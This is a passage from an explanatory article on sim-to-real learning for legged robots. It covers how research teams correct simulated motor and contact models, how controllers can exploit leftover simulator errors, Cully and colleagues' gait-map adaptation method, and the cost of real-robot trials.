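This comparison is hard for walking robots, because a small error at the start of the replay can grow until the two movements no longer match. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) avoid the problem by ignoring the order of the readings. They sort the real and simulated values for each joint and compare them pair by pair. If the real angles are 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulated ones are 12, 19 and 35, the average difference is 2.7 degrees.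 They do the same for joint speeds and commands.

Sorting each joint separately also discards the timing between joints, so two legs that swing together can give the same values as two legs that alternate. Dao and Fern argue that the corrections they consider hardly affect this timing. With less than five minutes of data from a real four-legged robot, their method substantially reduced the robot's drift off course, even when it walked on two legs.

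### A jump that failed on landing

*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that correcting simulated motors can prevent an exploit. The researchers recorded 6.5 minutes of walking by a Unitree G1 humanoid and trained a network to correct the simulated joint commands.

The team's simulator models contact by letting feet sink slightly into the floor, and raising the robot by two millimetres roughly halved the supporting force. If a replay started at the wrong height, the network would learn to compensate for that mistake instead of correcting the motors. The team therefore first trained another network to estimate the foot position that would reproduce the real forces.

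They then used reinforcement learning to train controllers with and without the correction. At the same running speeds, the controllers trained with it used 20% less torque on the robot. When the commanded speed rose to three metres per second, the controller trained without it triggered the motors' overheating protection within seconds, while the other kept running.

Fey and colleagues first trained the jumping controllers to copy a recorded jump, and both the corrected and uncorrected versions worked on the robot. They then rewarded the controllers for jumping higher. After this second stage, the uncorrected controller failed on landing, while the corrected one jumped higher and landed stably. The team says this is consistent with the uncorrected controller exploiting errors in the motor model.

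The uncorrected controller failed only after training had rewarded height, which supports this explanation. The uncorrected controllers had also trained with more varied robot physics than the corrected ones, so domain randomisation did not prevent the failure. But the researchers did not establish which motor error the jump relied on, and a higher jump is harder to land in any case.

### New exploits after a correction

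A new search may find the errors that a correction leaves in place, as it may with a patched simulator. Fey and colleagues left the simulator's contact solver and integration method unchanged, so a gait could still gain energy from a contact error.

The correction can also be wrong for movements missing from the data. Dao and Fern aim for accuracy only near the current controller's behaviour. They run the controller on the robot, correct the simulator and retrain the controller, and they can repeat this until the remaining difference is small. But retraining changes the controller, and a new gait may move the joints faster than anything in the recordings. The network then has to extrapolate, much like a world model outside its training data.

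How soon this becomes a problem varies. Fey's network had learned only from walking, yet it reduced the error in predicted torque by 69% on recordings of running. Its only inputs were the recent speed and position error of each joint, so it had less opportunity to memorise a particular gait.

*QuadVerse* (2026), which uses about ten minutes of data from a four-legged robot, caps the size of the correction:

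command in simulation = controller's command + correction, limited to ±*δ*

Capping the network's corrections probably limits how much a controller can gain from a wrong one, but it prevents the network from fully correcting a large motor error. *QuadVerse* also replays the recordings on a model of the real terrain instead of a flat floor, so that the network does not treat the effect of a bump as a motor error.

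### Searching 13,000 gaits on the robot

An engineer can also leave the simulator's errors in place and let the robot choose among many simulated gaits. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did this in the project that produced the elbow walk, described in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They designed the method for damaged robots, but it also works when the robot is intact and the simulator is wrong.

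The quality-diversity algorithm first simulated millions of gaits. It grouped them by how much each of the six legs touched the ground, with five levels per leg, which gave 15,625 possible types of gait. The finished map held the fastest gait found for about 13,000 of these types.

The robot then tried a promising gait, measured its own speed with a camera and updated its predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the update is

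new prediction = old prediction + *s* · (measured speed − predicted speed)

where *s* is the similarity to the tested gait, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait, but the robot reaches only 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.38 drops to 0.14, while one with a similarity of 0.05 and a prediction of 0.33 drops only to about 0.32. The robot would therefore probably try the second kind next. It stops when a tested gait exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

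The update is the same whether the tested gait needed a missing leg or exploited an error in how the simulator models contact. One disappointing trial can therefore steer the robot away from a group of similar exploits without anyone identifying the error.

Cully and colleagues ran 240 experiments on the robot with eight separately evolved maps. The table compares the median speed after adaptation with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

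| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

The undamaged robot needed a median of three trials, or 24 seconds. With damage, it typically needed eight trials and about a minute. Searching the gait's 36 parameters without the map did not find working controllers.

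The map may lack a gait that would have worked on the real robot because an exploit with a higher simulated speed took its place. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* addresses this by including predicted transferability in the search for the collection of gaits.

### The cost of real trials

Buckingham and Bongard note that 500 evaluations on Hornby's robot dogs took about 25 hours, or three minutes each. At that rate, the ten real trials in one run of the transferability approach would take half an hour, while doing its 8,000 simulated rollouts on a real robot would take almost 17 days without a break.

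A correction based on early recordings may also stop fitting the robot as its motors and joints wear. An engineer with only ten trials can repeat few, if any, of them, even though a robot with a chaotic gait may travel a very different distance the next time.

Testing a suspected exploit can also endanger the robot, as the failed landing suggests. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not try hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from damage, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

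Buckingham and Bongard propose putting a slower, more accurate simulator between a fast, crude one and the real robot, which could catch some failures before they reach the hardware. For the same amount of computation, robots that started evolving in the crude simulator did better in the accurate one than robots that evolved only in the accurate one. This worked only when the task was hard enough and the robots' bodies evolved along with their controllers. The experiment used two simulators and no physical robot, so it did not measure how many real trials this approach would save.
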